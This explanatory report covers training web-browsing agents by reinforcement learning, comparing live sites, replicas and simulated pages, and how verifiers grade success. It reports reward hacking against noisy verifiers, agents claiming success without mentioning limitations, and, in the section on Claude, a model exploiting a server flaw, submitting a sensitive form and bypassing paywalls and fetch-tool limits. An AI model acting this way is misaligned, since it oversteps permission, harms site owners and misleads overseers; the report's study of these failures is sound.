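# Training browsing agents on task-success signals: reinforcement learning and synthetic trajectories

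## What a browsing agent, a task and a reward are

A browsing agent is a language model that carries out tasks in a web browser, one action at a time. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as finding a cheap flight or deleting an old forum post, and the model reads pages, clicks and types until it stops and reports back. Its environment is the site or sites it acts on, including the data stored there and, if the developers control the sites, a way to reset them. A task is an instruction plus a starting page. To train on a task, developers also need a verifier, which determines afterwards whether the attempt succeeded.

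### One episode

Suppose the instruction is to book a room for two guests at a small hotel, arriving on 14 March and leaving on 16 March, for less than 150 euros a night, and to report the booking number.

A control program, called the harness, opens the hotel's front page and sends the model the instruction along with a representation of the page. This can be a screenshot, the raw HTML, or the accessibility tree, which is a compact text outline that lists each link, button and field with its label. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers all three.

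The model replies with a few sentences of reasoning and an action. Here it might reason that the search form needs dates first, and then click the arrival field, which it identifies by screen coordinates or by a number that the harness has attached to the field. The browser executes the click, a calendar opens, and the harness sends back a new screenshot. The model picks the two dates and presses search. A list of rooms appears, but the guest box still shows its default of one, so the model opens the box, chooses two and searches again. It selects a double room at 130 euros, fills in a name and an e-mail address, and presses the booking button. When a page with a booking number loads, the model issues an action that ends the task and gives the number as its final answer.

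That is one rollout, and the record of its pages, reasoning, actions and final answer is a trajectory. An episode also ends when the agent runs out of steps. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) allowed 15 steps, while most of the office tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) allow 120 turns.

At each step, the model has only the earlier information that the harness sends it again, and screenshots take up a lot of space. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, note that a 30-step trajectory can overflow a context of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Harnesses therefore drop old screenshots and keep text. The harness used by He and colleagues sent the three latest observations along with all earlier thoughts and actions. Yang and colleagues got strong results with only the current screenshot, the model's past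 reasoning, and short messages on what each action had changed. With this approach, the model can use the price on the results page later only if it wrote the price down.

### The formal setting

Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a five-part mathematical model of an actor that makes a sequence of choices without seeing the whole situation.

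- *S* is the set of states. A state includes everything that determines what can happen next: the open page, the contents of the form, the hotel's reservation table.
- *O* is the set of observations, such as screenshots.
- *A* is the set of actions. Yang and colleagues used 13, among them clicking, writing, scrolling, switching tabs and finishing.
- *T* is the transition function, which gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) from the current state and the action.
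- *R* is the reward function, which turns what happened into a number.

At step *t*, the agent chooses its action aₜ based on the history hₜ = (q, o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where q is the task, the o's are observations and the a's are actions. The model is the policy π, which assigns a probability to each possible response given that history. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected reward E[R(τ)], averaged over tasks and over the trajectories τ that the policy produces.

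The hotel example is partially observable because the reservation table is part of the state, but the agent sees only the confirmation page. Any verifier without access to the hotel's database also has only that page to check.

Transitions differ between kinds of site. WebArena uses self-hosted websites, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. On a live site, which is a public website that the trainer can't control or reset, the result can vary. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose home page displays different products at each visit, so the same series of clicks can lead to a different result.

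The reward usually arrives only at the end, as one number for the whole trajectory: an outcome reward. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, a simulated online shop, computed it at the moment of purchase:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

One of their instructions asks for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles, good in rain, for less than 90 dollars. It contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is four. An agent that buys waterproof, soft-soled sneakers for 80 dollars, but in red, earns 3/4. The type match lowers the score for a product of the wrong kind, such as plant-based meat instead of butter, even when both are cruelty-free and come in packs of two. Only a reward of 1 counts as success.

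Many later training set-ups give no partial credit. Yang and colleagues give a positive reward to a successful trajectory with properly formatted responses, a negative one to a trajectory that ends in repeated format errors, and zero to the rest. The booking above took about a dozen actions. An agent with an even chance of getting each of twelve actions right would finish once in 4,096 attempts on average, and the zeros from the failed attempts would not show which action went wrong. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, identified this as a notable problem for web tasks, because learning stagnates when an agent cannot find a successful sequence by trial and error.

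### Two uses of a success signal

The simpler use is as a filter. Developers run an agent on many tasks, discard the failures, and train a model to reproduce the successes. This training, called supervised fine-tuning, makes each recorded response more probable given the history that preceded it. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) collected attempts at 1,920 WebShop tasks and kept only those with the full task score. This left 497 trajectories from a 4-billion-parameter model and 567 from a 9-billion-parameter model.

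In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict is the reward. The agent attempts a task, the verifier scores the attempt (a rollout), and the algorithm makes the actions in high-reward rollouts more likely. The updated agent then produces the next batch of rollouts, so the training data change as the agent does. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts of the same task, so a failed rollout can make the actions in it less likely.

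These uses overlap more than their names suggest. If successes earn 1 and failures 0, and the algorithm subtracts no average, failures contribute nothing to the update. The training is then supervised fine-tuning on the agent's own fresh successes. Bai and colleagues describe their method as a simple form of reinforcement learning, while Yang and colleagues classify the same method as online filtered behavioural cloning, or repeated imitation of successful attempts.

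Yang and colleagues used a success signal both to select training examples and as the reward in reinforcement learning. A large open model attempted each of 15,601 tasks four times, and GPT-4.1 judged which attempts had succeeded. The researchers selected 412 of the successful trajectories for a warm start, a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Their 4-billion-parameter OpenWebRL agent then practised on about 2,200 tasks on live sites, with GPT-4.1 again judging success. It outperformed MolmoWeb, a larger, earlier open agent trained on 278,000 curated trajectories.

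A typical training run in that project needed 43,200 verdicts, far too many for people to give, so the verifier has to be automatic. Its mistakes then affect training. If the verifier passes a failed attempt (a false positive), a bad example enters the filtered dataset. In reinforcement learning, a false positive can do more damage because the agent can learn to repeat that kind of attempt. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that the algorithm will optimise for the verifier's noise. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

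### Why web tasks are hard to verify

A grader can check the answers to many mathematics problems against a known number, and can check a program by running tests. Some web tasks, such as looking up a fixed fact, are just as easy to check, but most tasks in WebVoyager are not. Only 22.3% of its questions have a stable, complete list of correct answers. The others ask for summaries, have too many valid answers to list, or depend on current information such as ticket prices.

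Tasks that change something, such as booking a hotel room for two, are hard to check for a different reason, because the result is stored in the site's database. On a replica site, a working imitation whose database the trainer owns, a program can look up the reservation, which is called a state check. On the real site, the trainer has to rely on what the browser displayed, and commonly gives the screenshots and the list of actions to a second language model, called the judge model. The judge model might miss a mistake such as leaving the number of guests at one, because the confirmation page might look almost the same.

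Agents can't be relied on to judge their own success. Artificial Analysis examined 400 finished attempts that had lost points on its office tasks. In 349 of them, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

Websites also change after the tasks are written. Xue, Qi and colleagues' *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection built on real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. A rule that checks for a particular web address fails once the site's owner changes that address.

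Checking whether an agent has completed a task can take a lot of work, even with full access to the computer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 134 evaluation functions for the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser use, and occasionally used reverse engineering, for instance to decrypt account information in an e-mail program. Such checks can still be wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 trajectories that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Most of these were false negatives, in which the evaluator rejected a successful attempt, and the rest came from broken tasks. Because the audit covered only trajectories scored as failures, it does not show how often such benchmarks score failed attempts as successes.

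### From World of Bits to training on live sites

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) argued that web tasks need a well-defined reward and must be reproducible even though the web keeps changing. Both requirements still hold. They had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate the answers on real websites, and stored the network traffic so that agents could practise on an offline approximation of the sites. The agents learned from the demonstrations and by reinforcement learning.

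WebShop followed in 2022 with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. It scored each purchase automatically, so no person had to. The best agent succeeded on 29% of tasks, compared with 59% for human experts. When Yao and colleagues moved their agents to Amazon and eBay, performance stayed similar. This was an early sign that training in a simulation could carry over to real sites, though only for shopping tasks.

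WebArena widened the range of sites a year later, with working versions of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system. Zhou and colleagues prompted existing language models rather than training agents for it. The best model, GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

From 2024, researchers returned to reinforcement learning, starting from language models that could already read a page and follow an instruction. According to a comparison by Yang and colleagues, WebRL and WebAgent-R1 both trained text-reading agents on self-hosted sites, with WebRL using a trained judge model for rewards and WebAgent-R1 using rules. PAE (Proposer-Agent-Evaluator) moved to screenshots and live sites, and used a prompted model to judge success. WebGym, released in January 2026, increased the number of available tasks to about 292,000. Training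 on it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites it had not seen in training. OpenWebRL followed in June.

Companies also pursued this line of work in their products. Casey Chu, a developer of ChatGPT agent, traced the project back to about 2017 and said its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

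### The main benchmarks

Four test sets recur throughout this research.

| Benchmark | Contents | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (2023) | 812 tasks from 241 templates, on self-hosted sites | Programs check the answer or the site's data; a language model compares free-form answers |
| WebVoyager (2024) | 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub | Human evaluators, or a judge model that sees the final screenshots and the answer |
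| Online-Mind2Web (2025) | 300 tasks on 136 live sites | Human annotators, or WebJudge, a judge model that selects key screenshots |
| OSWorld (2024) | 369 tasks in desktop and web applications | A script for each task inspects files, settings or pages afterwards |

Evaluations that share a benchmark's name can use different tests. *Surfer 2* (2025) used 590 WebVoyager tasks, switched those that depended on Google to Bing, and replaced the single judge with a majority vote of three. WebVoyager is also easier than it looks. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google and opened a result, and it solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

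Benchmark scores have risen fast. The best model in the original OSWorld study scored 12.24%, against about 72% for people. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, reported 83.4% for Claude Opus 5. In human evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, the best agent tested by Xue and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, reached 61% in 2025, and Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* listed a leading result of 97.7% in August 2026. Much of the published work on training uses far smaller open models, such as the 4-billion-parameter agent of Yang and colleagues, which scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Harder tests have appeared for the strongest systems. On one of them, OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long workflows, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task.

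## Training on live sites, copies of sites or simulations

Developers can train a browsing agent on public websites, on copies of websites that they run on their own machines, or in a simulation where a language model generates each page as the agent goes along.

### What training asks of an environment

Reinforcement learning places five requirements on an environment, according to Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, in *Echoverse*, a set of practice sites from Microsoft Research.

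- An exact reset. GRPO compares several attempts at one task, so all of them should start from the same state. If the first of eight rollouts books a hotel's last double room, the other seven fail for a reason that has nothing to do with their own actions.
- Many episodes. The Echoverse team's own run was short, and it still took 128 rollouts per update for 50 updates, or 6,400 episodes. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, a project at Apple, used 1,024 rollouts per update.
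- A trustworthy reward. The algorithm reinforces whatever the verifier passes, including its mistakes.
- Tasks that keep their meaning. A request for a room on 14 March has no solution on 15 March, and a redesign can move or remove the page a task depends on. A benchmark can tolerate some of this drift, but a training run repeats its tasks over and over and needs them to stay the same.
- Safety when the agent breaks something. Early in training an agent clicks on many wrong things, and on a real site some of those clicks place orders or send messages.

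Pandya and colleagues build replica sites, and these five requirements suit replicas well. None of the five covers how closely an environment resembles the real web or how many different sites it contains. In their summary, Amazon AGI Lab's list does include realism, along with varied data, room to explore, correct verifiers and stable infrastructure.

| | Live sites | Recorded traffic | Replica sites | Learned page model |
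|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reset | No | Yes | Yes, from a saved database | Yes, from a stored page |
| Limit on parallel episodes | Blocking and rate limits | Own hardware | Own hardware | Own hardware |
| Usual source of reward | Judge model | Judge model | State check or judge model | Judge model |
| Tasks keep their meaning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistakes affect real people | Yes | No | No | No |
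| Main weakness | Little control | Only recorded pages exist | Differences from the real site | Wrongly predicted pages |

### Self-hosted sites

Researchers can freely reset and break WebArena's self-hosted sites, but agents practising at the same time can interfere with one another. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *WEBSERV* that several agents shared one server in the WebAgent-R1 project. If one agent put an item in the shopping cart, another could find it there, which made the training signal inconsistent.

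The remedy is to give every rollout its own copy of the server in a container, which is a sealed-off package that holds a program and its files. Docker, the usual container software, copies an entire file of several gigabytes each time it starts WebArena's shop. WebServ uses different container software, Incus, on a file system that copies only the blocks that change. Lu and colleagues measured an average launch time of 1.78 seconds with WebServ and 8.96 seconds with Docker. Each new container took 28 megabytes of storage instead of 6.78 gigabytes, though memory use was slightly higher. One large server could run more than 200 containers at once. The team timed containers started one after another with a warm disk cache, so the results are weaker evidence of how long launches take when hundreds start together.

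WebServ can also copy a running container. A trainer could pause an episode at a difficult choice, make several copies, and let the agent try a different action in each. To keep observations consistent, WebServ waits until the page has had no open network requests for a set time, such as half a second, before it shows the agent the result of an action.

Lu and colleagues tested WebServ with prompted models but did not train an agent on it, so its benefit to training is only inferred from the speed figures. Containers also don't add variety to WebArena, which has only a handful of sites, and someone had to set up each one by hand.

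### Recorded web traffic

Kar and colleagues get more variety by recording real websites. When a browser opens a page, it sends requests to the site's server and receives text, images and code in return. Their system, Weblica, stores these exchanges while an agent carries out a task. Later it answers the same requests from storage, with the network disconnected.

World of Bits also replayed recorded web traffic, in 2017. This is difficult because requests rarely repeat exactly. Many contain a timestamp or a session code that changes with every visit, so a simple lookup finds no match in the recording. Weblica replays each session once, collects the requests that failed, and matches them approximately with the recorded ones to find which parts changed. It then generates rules for that site that remove the changeable parts before the lookup. Kar and colleagues then ran an agent on the recordings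 and kept only the sessions in which it completed the task. This left 15,600 recorded environments, from a pool of tasks that covered 146,000 websites.

A recording contains only the responses that the server gave at the time. If the agent in training takes a route that the recorded agent never tried, the page may be missing. Actions that change stored data are also hard to reproduce, because the recording doesn't include the server that would process them.

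For those tasks, Kar and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write about 2,800 small websites. Each combines a skill such as picking a date, one of 1,160 subjects from aviation to yoga studios, and one of 961 visual styles. Without the assigned subjects and styles, the generated sites looked much alike. The sites have no server-side database, and the browser stores data such as the contents of a cart. GPT-4o assigned the reward as a judge model and agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time.

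Using local sites cut the time from an action to the next screenshot from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds, and training as a whole ran 30–40% faster. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web's live sites, up from 28.6% for the original model.

The team also compared the two kinds of environment. Training on generated sites alone gave 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, and training on recordings alone gave 35.3%. On DeepShop, a shopping benchmark, training on recordings scored 1.6 points higher, which is within the variation between repeated runs. No mixture of the two did better. Recordings of real pages therefore had no clear advantage over generated sites, perhaps because the generated sites let the agent do more.

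### Replica sites written by coding agents

A coding agent can also copy a particular website, including a database. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes a system called VeriEnv, which gives GPT-5.2 screenshots of a real site and access to a file system and a terminal. The model writes the site's code, fills a database, and adds scripts that start and reset the server. It also writes a small programming library that lets a verifier query the database. Then it opens the copy in a browser, looks for faults, and fixes them. Building a site and writing its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average.

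The collection covers 149 sites and 7,400 tasks. In an analysis of attempts to copy 136 sites, 39 never became usable, often because a start-up script was missing or the system had failed to generate tasks. Sites built around video or PDF files were harder to copy.

Four graduate students checked a sample of the results. Navigation and forms always worked, filters worked 88% of the time and search worked 81% of the time. The automatic validator judged task completion correctly in only 76% of cases. Owning the site makes an exact reset possible, but most of the validator's errors came from resets that filled the database with different random data, so the stored answers no longer matched.

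Chae and colleagues trained two small models on successful trajectories from 97 of the copies, after excluding sites that appear in the tests. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, Qwen3-4B rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%. On 220 live tasks from Online-Mind2Web, Qwen rose from 13.2% to 20.5% and Llama from 11.4% to 24.6%. Llama scored almost as high on the live tasks, 24.1%, when trained on an existing collection of trajectories, which Chae and colleagues attribute to overlap between that collection and the benchmark. The models' scores generally improved as trajectories from more of the copied sites were added. Chae and colleagues have not yet used the copies for reinforcement learning.

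In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) present CUA-Gym-Hub, a set of 94 mock web applications that they chose using data on occupations and software use. One agent researches the real product and writes a specification, another writes the application, and a third tries every button and field and reports discrepancies to the second.

Every application accepts a description of its starting state. The same mail program can open with an empty inbox, a few threads about an approaching deadline, or a huge backlog, and each starting state supports different tasks without new code. The application keeps each session's changes separate, so many agents can use it without seeing each other's work. This solves the shared-cart problem without a separate container for each rollout.

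Wang and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning on tasks from these applications and from desktop programs. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, which they did not use in training, the smaller model rose only from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger from 54.0% to 56.0%. Increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 improved performance more than adding trajectories from the same environments did.

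### How Echoverse builds and repairs a site

Echoverse has fewer sites, but more work went into each. It has ten full applications, including a bank, a mail service and a lodging marketplace called EchoStay. It also has two collections of pages for practicing a single control, such as a date picker. EchoStay's database has 23 tables and about 3,700 listings from a public dataset of real short-term rentals. Agents build most of Echoverse under human supervision.

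1. People write seeds by hand: typical scenarios, tasks and features that the site should support.
2. Agents expand the seeds into a detailed specification.
3. They turn the specification into claims that a machine can check. For a hotel site, one such claim might be that choosing two guests and pressing "book" stores a reservation for two.
4. Agents generate the application, with its interface, server code and database.
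5. Verifier agents test every claim by operating the interface and reading the database behind it. Other agents group the failures by cause and repair the layer at fault. If a repair breaks something else, they undo it.
6. Once at least 95% of the claims hold and no serious fault remains, agents write tasks about items that exist in the database, and check that a user could complete each one through the interface.

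The agents that build a site don't approve their own work. The repairing agents may rewrite a task, but they may not lower its requirements to raise the pass rate. Each finished task has a check against the database, and each rollout gets its own copy.

The testing continues after training starts, because a failed rollout can point to a fault in the site. On EchoStay, a guest-count control did not respond properly to agents and silently kept its default value, so a booking for two guests could never register as correct. Human testers can easily miss this kind of fault, because people set a guest count without thinking about it. An agent trained on the broken site could have learned to avoid a normal control.

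Repairing the control raised the share of affected bookings an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. On the forum, interface repairs and faster page loading raised the number of tasks solved in one group of 37 from 0 to 36. In the chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%. The code-hosting site lacked a button for a feature that existed in its server code.

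Pandya and colleagues then compared models trained on two versions of EchoStay. The model trained on the first version scored 16.2%, and the model trained on the second scored 38.5%. GPT-5.4, which had supplied the example trajectories, scored 50.4%. They tested each trained model on the version it was trained on, so the increase combines the effects of better training and a changed test. Pandya and colleagues argue that the two effects are inseparable, because a site with a broken guest control cannot offer tasks that need it. That explains why the tasks differ, but running both models on the second version's tasks would still show how much the training had improved.

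Training in Echoverse also improved performance on real websites. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on all twelve environments, without any live-site data, rose from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web. Pandya and colleagues expected modest gains because those benchmarks mostly involve looking things up on public pages, while Echoverse focuses on changing data behind a login.

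### A model that imagines the next page

A developer can also train an agent without a working site. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the web server with a language model that predicts the next page from the agent's action and the current page, given as an accessibility tree. Researchers call such a predictor a world model. Because most actions change only a small part of a page, the model first describes the change and then applies it to the old page. It learned to do this from recorded steps on real and self-hosted sites.

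The agent then practises on imagined pages, and a model checks at the end whether it completed the task. Each imagined episode lasts at most five steps. Many episodes begin partway through a recorded trajectory so that training covers the later stages of long tasks. Ding and colleagues also replaced half of the imagined trajectories with real successful ones.

The 8-billion-parameter agent scored 31.0% on WebArena, compared with 15.8% for the starting agent and 26.7% for one trained with WebRL. On WebVoyager, it averaged 35.4% across 13 live sites, compared with about 28.5% for the starting agent and 30.8% for the WebRL agent.

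The world model's mistakes explain the five-step limit. For actions that change part of a page, the model described the change correctly 97% of the time. About 36% of actions load a new page, and it got about 12% of those completely wrong, or roughly 4% of all steps. If these errors occurred independently, about 20% of five-step episodes and nearly 75% of 30-step episodes would contain at least one. In the experiments, performance peaked at four to five steps and fell with longer episodes.

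The agents also needed real data. Those trained only on imagined trajectories did worse than the supervised baseline. Agents trained with about 40% real trajectories did much better, and adding more helped little. The world model also needed its own training. When the team used the same language model without that training, the agent scored 20.9% on WebArena and 28.6% on WebVoyager, the latter close to its starting score.

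A site simulated by a model is easy to reset and can't harm anyone, but it has no database. Models generate both the page that confirms a booking and the verdict that the booking succeeded, and neither can be checked against a real record.

### The dispute over live sites

Two teams have successfully trained agents on the live web with reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues with WebGym and Yang and colleagues with OpenWebRL. Pandya and colleagues say the live web cannot support reinforcement learning because it meets none of their five requirements, but this is too strong as a claim about all browsing tasks.

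The objection is much stronger for tasks behind a login. No trainer can let an agent make thousands of practice transfers from a real bank account, or send thousands of trial messages to strangers. Most live benchmarks avoid such tasks for the same reason, so good results on those benchmarks don't show that live training would work for tasks behind a login.

On public pages, the main problem is noise. Kar and colleagues write that timeouts and bot detection made WebGym's training unstable. When Pandya and colleagues tested their starting model on WebVoyager, it scored 50.9% from an ordinary data centre and 66.5% through a commercial browser service that gets around such blocks. That gain was three times as large as the gain from training on all twelve Echoverse environments. In reinforcement learning, a blocked rollout would normally count as a failure, so the algorithm would discourage actions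 that may have been correct. A browser service removes some of this noise, but it doesn't stop pages from changing or provide a way to reset them.

Live sites are more varied and realistic than copies or simulations. The 4-billion-parameter OpenWebRL agent, trained on live sites, scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, while Weblica's agent of the same size, trained on recorded and generated sites, scored 35.2%. This at best suggests that live training helps, because the projects differ in much besides the environment. For instance, OpenWebRL's warm start used 412 trajectories and Weblica's used 51,700.

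Chae and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training one agent on copies of WebArena sites and another with PAE, an earlier method that trains agents on the original sites. The agent trained on copies improved more, but the two methods also used different tasks and verifiers, so the result can't be credited to the environment alone. For now, live training has worked for finding information on public pages, and tasks that change private data need a replica. Developers can also combine the two, as Microsoft did when it trained its earlier Fara agents on trajectories collected on both live and synthetic sites.

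### What Claude did on real sites

Agents can also cause problems when looking things up. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

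Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

These actions happened during evaluations and internal use. Training could make them more common, because the agent attempts far more tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever succeeds. If an agent gets the right answer by evading a paywall, a verifier that checks only the answer will count the attempt as a success. Restricting live training to tasks that only require reading information would not prevent this, since two of the four kinds of action were ways to access information.

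*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

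## Checking success from the site's own data

On a replica site, a state check can read the result of an attempt from the database. How to write the check depends on the task, and Pandya and colleagues divide Echoverse's tasks into three kinds.

- A read task asks for information that the site already holds, such as the price of a room. The check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer.
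- A write task changes the data, for example by cancelling a booking. The check looks for a reference change in the database.
- A mixed task requires both, such as booking a room and reporting the total price. It has a reference answer and a reference change.

Of the 353 different tasks that the team used for reinforcement learning, 65 were read tasks, 108 were write tasks and 180 were mixed.

### How Echoverse grades an attempt

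When an agent writes a task, it queries the site's starting data in SQL, the standard language for databases, and stores the result as the reference. If it relied on a screenshot or a model's memory instead, it could store a wrong answer. The reference stays correct only while the starting data stay the same, so the team regenerates and revalidates it after any change. A mismatch between the reference and the starting data caused the grading failures in Echoverse's chat application.

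Each rollout begins with a fresh copy of the database. When the agent stops, a program called sqldiff compares the starting database with the one the agent left. It lists the SQL statements that would turn the first into the second by inserting, updating or deleting rows. Echoverse's check fails an agent that was asked to change something and did nothing, because the difference is empty. A check that examined only the final state would pass that agent if the requested state already existed, for instance if the e-mail it had to star already had a star.

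A language model makes the final comparison, because exact matching would reject too many correct results. An agent that reads "$288" on a page should pass when the database holds $287.62, and "150 MB" should match 157,286,400 bytes. In the reinforcement learning run, GPT-4.1 did this job. It received the task's goal, the reference, and either the agent's answer or the list of database changes. It did not receive the screenshots, the actions or the agent's own account of what it had done. It returned 0 or 1 with a short explanation. For a mixed task, the final score is the lower of the two:

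score = min(read score, write score)

Pandya and colleagues argue that this comparison is reliable because the model only has to decide whether two amounts agree, or whether a changed row has the required content. Their argument is a good reason to expect few errors, but it isn't a measurement of the error rate.

### One booking, three attempts

The hotel task from the start of this report needs two changes before this scheme can grade it. The agent could book any room under 150 euros a night, and several rooms might qualify. It also had to report the booking number, which does not exist until the agent books, so no query of the starting data can supply it. Suppose the task is instead to book the garden double for two guests from 14 to 16 March and report the total price.

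The task writer looks up the nightly price, 130 euros, and stores 260 euros as the reference answer. The reference change is a new reservation for that room, with those dates and two guests. After a correct attempt, sqldiff might produce this:

```
INSERT INTO reservations (id, room, arrival, departure, guests)
VALUES (5412, 'garden double', '2027-03-14', '2027-03-16', 2);
```

The booking number, 5412, has no counterpart in the reference, and the comparison model should ignore it.

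In a second attempt, the agent leaves the guest box at its default. The line is the same except that it ends in 1, and the reported price is still right because the hotel charges by the room. In a third, the site rejects the booking form because the phone number is missing, but the agent overlooks the error message and reports a completed booking for 260 euros.

| Attempt | Change in the database | Reported price | Write score | Read score | Final score |
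|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reservation for two guests | €260 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong guest count | Reservation for one guest | €260 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Booking that never landed | None | €260 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the scores would give both failed attempts half marks for a price that the agent could work out without booking anything. Taking the lower score gives them zero. A judge model with only the screenshots might pass the third attempt because the agent reports success. Pandya and colleagues name such false claims as one of the two main kinds of false positive they see. The other occurs when a judge accepts an answer the agent found on the public web. Here, such an answer fails unless it matches the replica's data.

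The second attempt also reveals a small gap in the comparison model's instructions. The score is 1 if all required changes are present, and 0 if none are present or the changes are completely wrong. A booking with the right room and dates but one guest too few fits neither definition. The sensible score is 0, but it would be safer to state this in the instructions.

A score of 0 also does not show whether the agent or the site caused the failure. EchoStay's broken guest-count control produced the same wrong reservation that an agent's mistake could have produced.

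### What the check lets pass

The instructions tell the comparison model to accept extra changes as long as the required one is present. Their example is an agent that marks an e-mail as read while starring it. Using an application normally causes many such side effects, so a check that rejected them all would fail many correct attempts.

An attempt can also pass this check after making harmful changes. Suppose the agent books the garden double for one guest, notices the mistake, and books a second room of the same type for two without cancelling the first. The attempt scores 1 because the database contains the required reservation, even though the customer has to pay for two rooms. Deleting a saved address or sending the hotel an unwanted message would not lower the score either. Reinforcement learning with this reward would not teach the agent to avoid such actions.

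Read tasks have a similar weakness. The comparison model accepts an answer with extra information if it includes the correct answer, so an agent that lists the price of every room might pass. The model may also accept a count that is close but wrong if the way the page displays numbers could explain the difference.

A trainer could make the check stricter by listing the records that a task may change and failing any attempt that changes others. The mock applications of CUA-Gym-Hub make this easier because they leave out fields that change just from viewing, such as the time of the last visit, before computing the difference. Some tasks need the stricter check. In one CUA-Gym task, the agent has to move the products of two vendors to a third and leave all other products alone. A check that looked only for the requested changes would pass an agent that also moved other products.

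Even a strict comparison of the site's data before and after a task misses what the agent did in between. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state.

### Wrong verdicts in both directions

One task in WebArena asks for the duration of a route. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang reports that the benchmark marked an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes" correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. The post attributes the error to a naive judge model and estimates that this judge and WebArena's strict text matching together misstate agents' success rates by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The judge made this error even though its task was narrow, much like that of Echoverse's comparison model. A program that does the arithmetic is safer when the answer is a number.

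Checks without a judge model also pass failed attempts. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's replies for expected text. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks. When the right response is to refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing matches the expected result.

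On sites that change, checks also often fail agents that did the task correctly. An OSWorld check searched a travel page for an element labelled "search-date", but the site's owner had removed that label. ddkang estimates that outdated checks like this lowered OSWorld's measured performance by 28 percentage points.

*WebArena Verified* attempts to repair WebArena without changing its sites. It audits all 812 tasks, rewrites ambiguous instructions and corrects checks that did not fit their tasks. The original benchmark often searched an answer for a piece of text, which can wrongly find "8" in "18" or miss "1,200" when the agent writes "1200". The new checks convert the agent's answer and the expected answer to the same type, such as a number or a date, before comparing them. For tasks that change data, they examine the site's stored data. Agents must also answer in a fixed format with an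 explicit status code, so the scoring program doesn't need to interpret free text. On the one agent tested, these repairs reduced false negatives by about 11%. AgentRewardBench, a test of judge models, also found that rule-based checks under-report success.

A check can also overlook the value that matters most. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) audited programs that grade office work at Scale AI, a company that produces training data. The tasks involved documents instead of websites, but like a state check, each program opens the agent's result and tests some property of it. Coding models had written 603 of the programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers.

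The team then corrupted the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks, the kind of error that makes a financial memo worthless. None of the corrupted documents failed, and 25 kept a perfect score. In the other 13, a check detected the error, but the grader averaged that check with so many other items that the total score fell by only between 0.4% and 10.7%.

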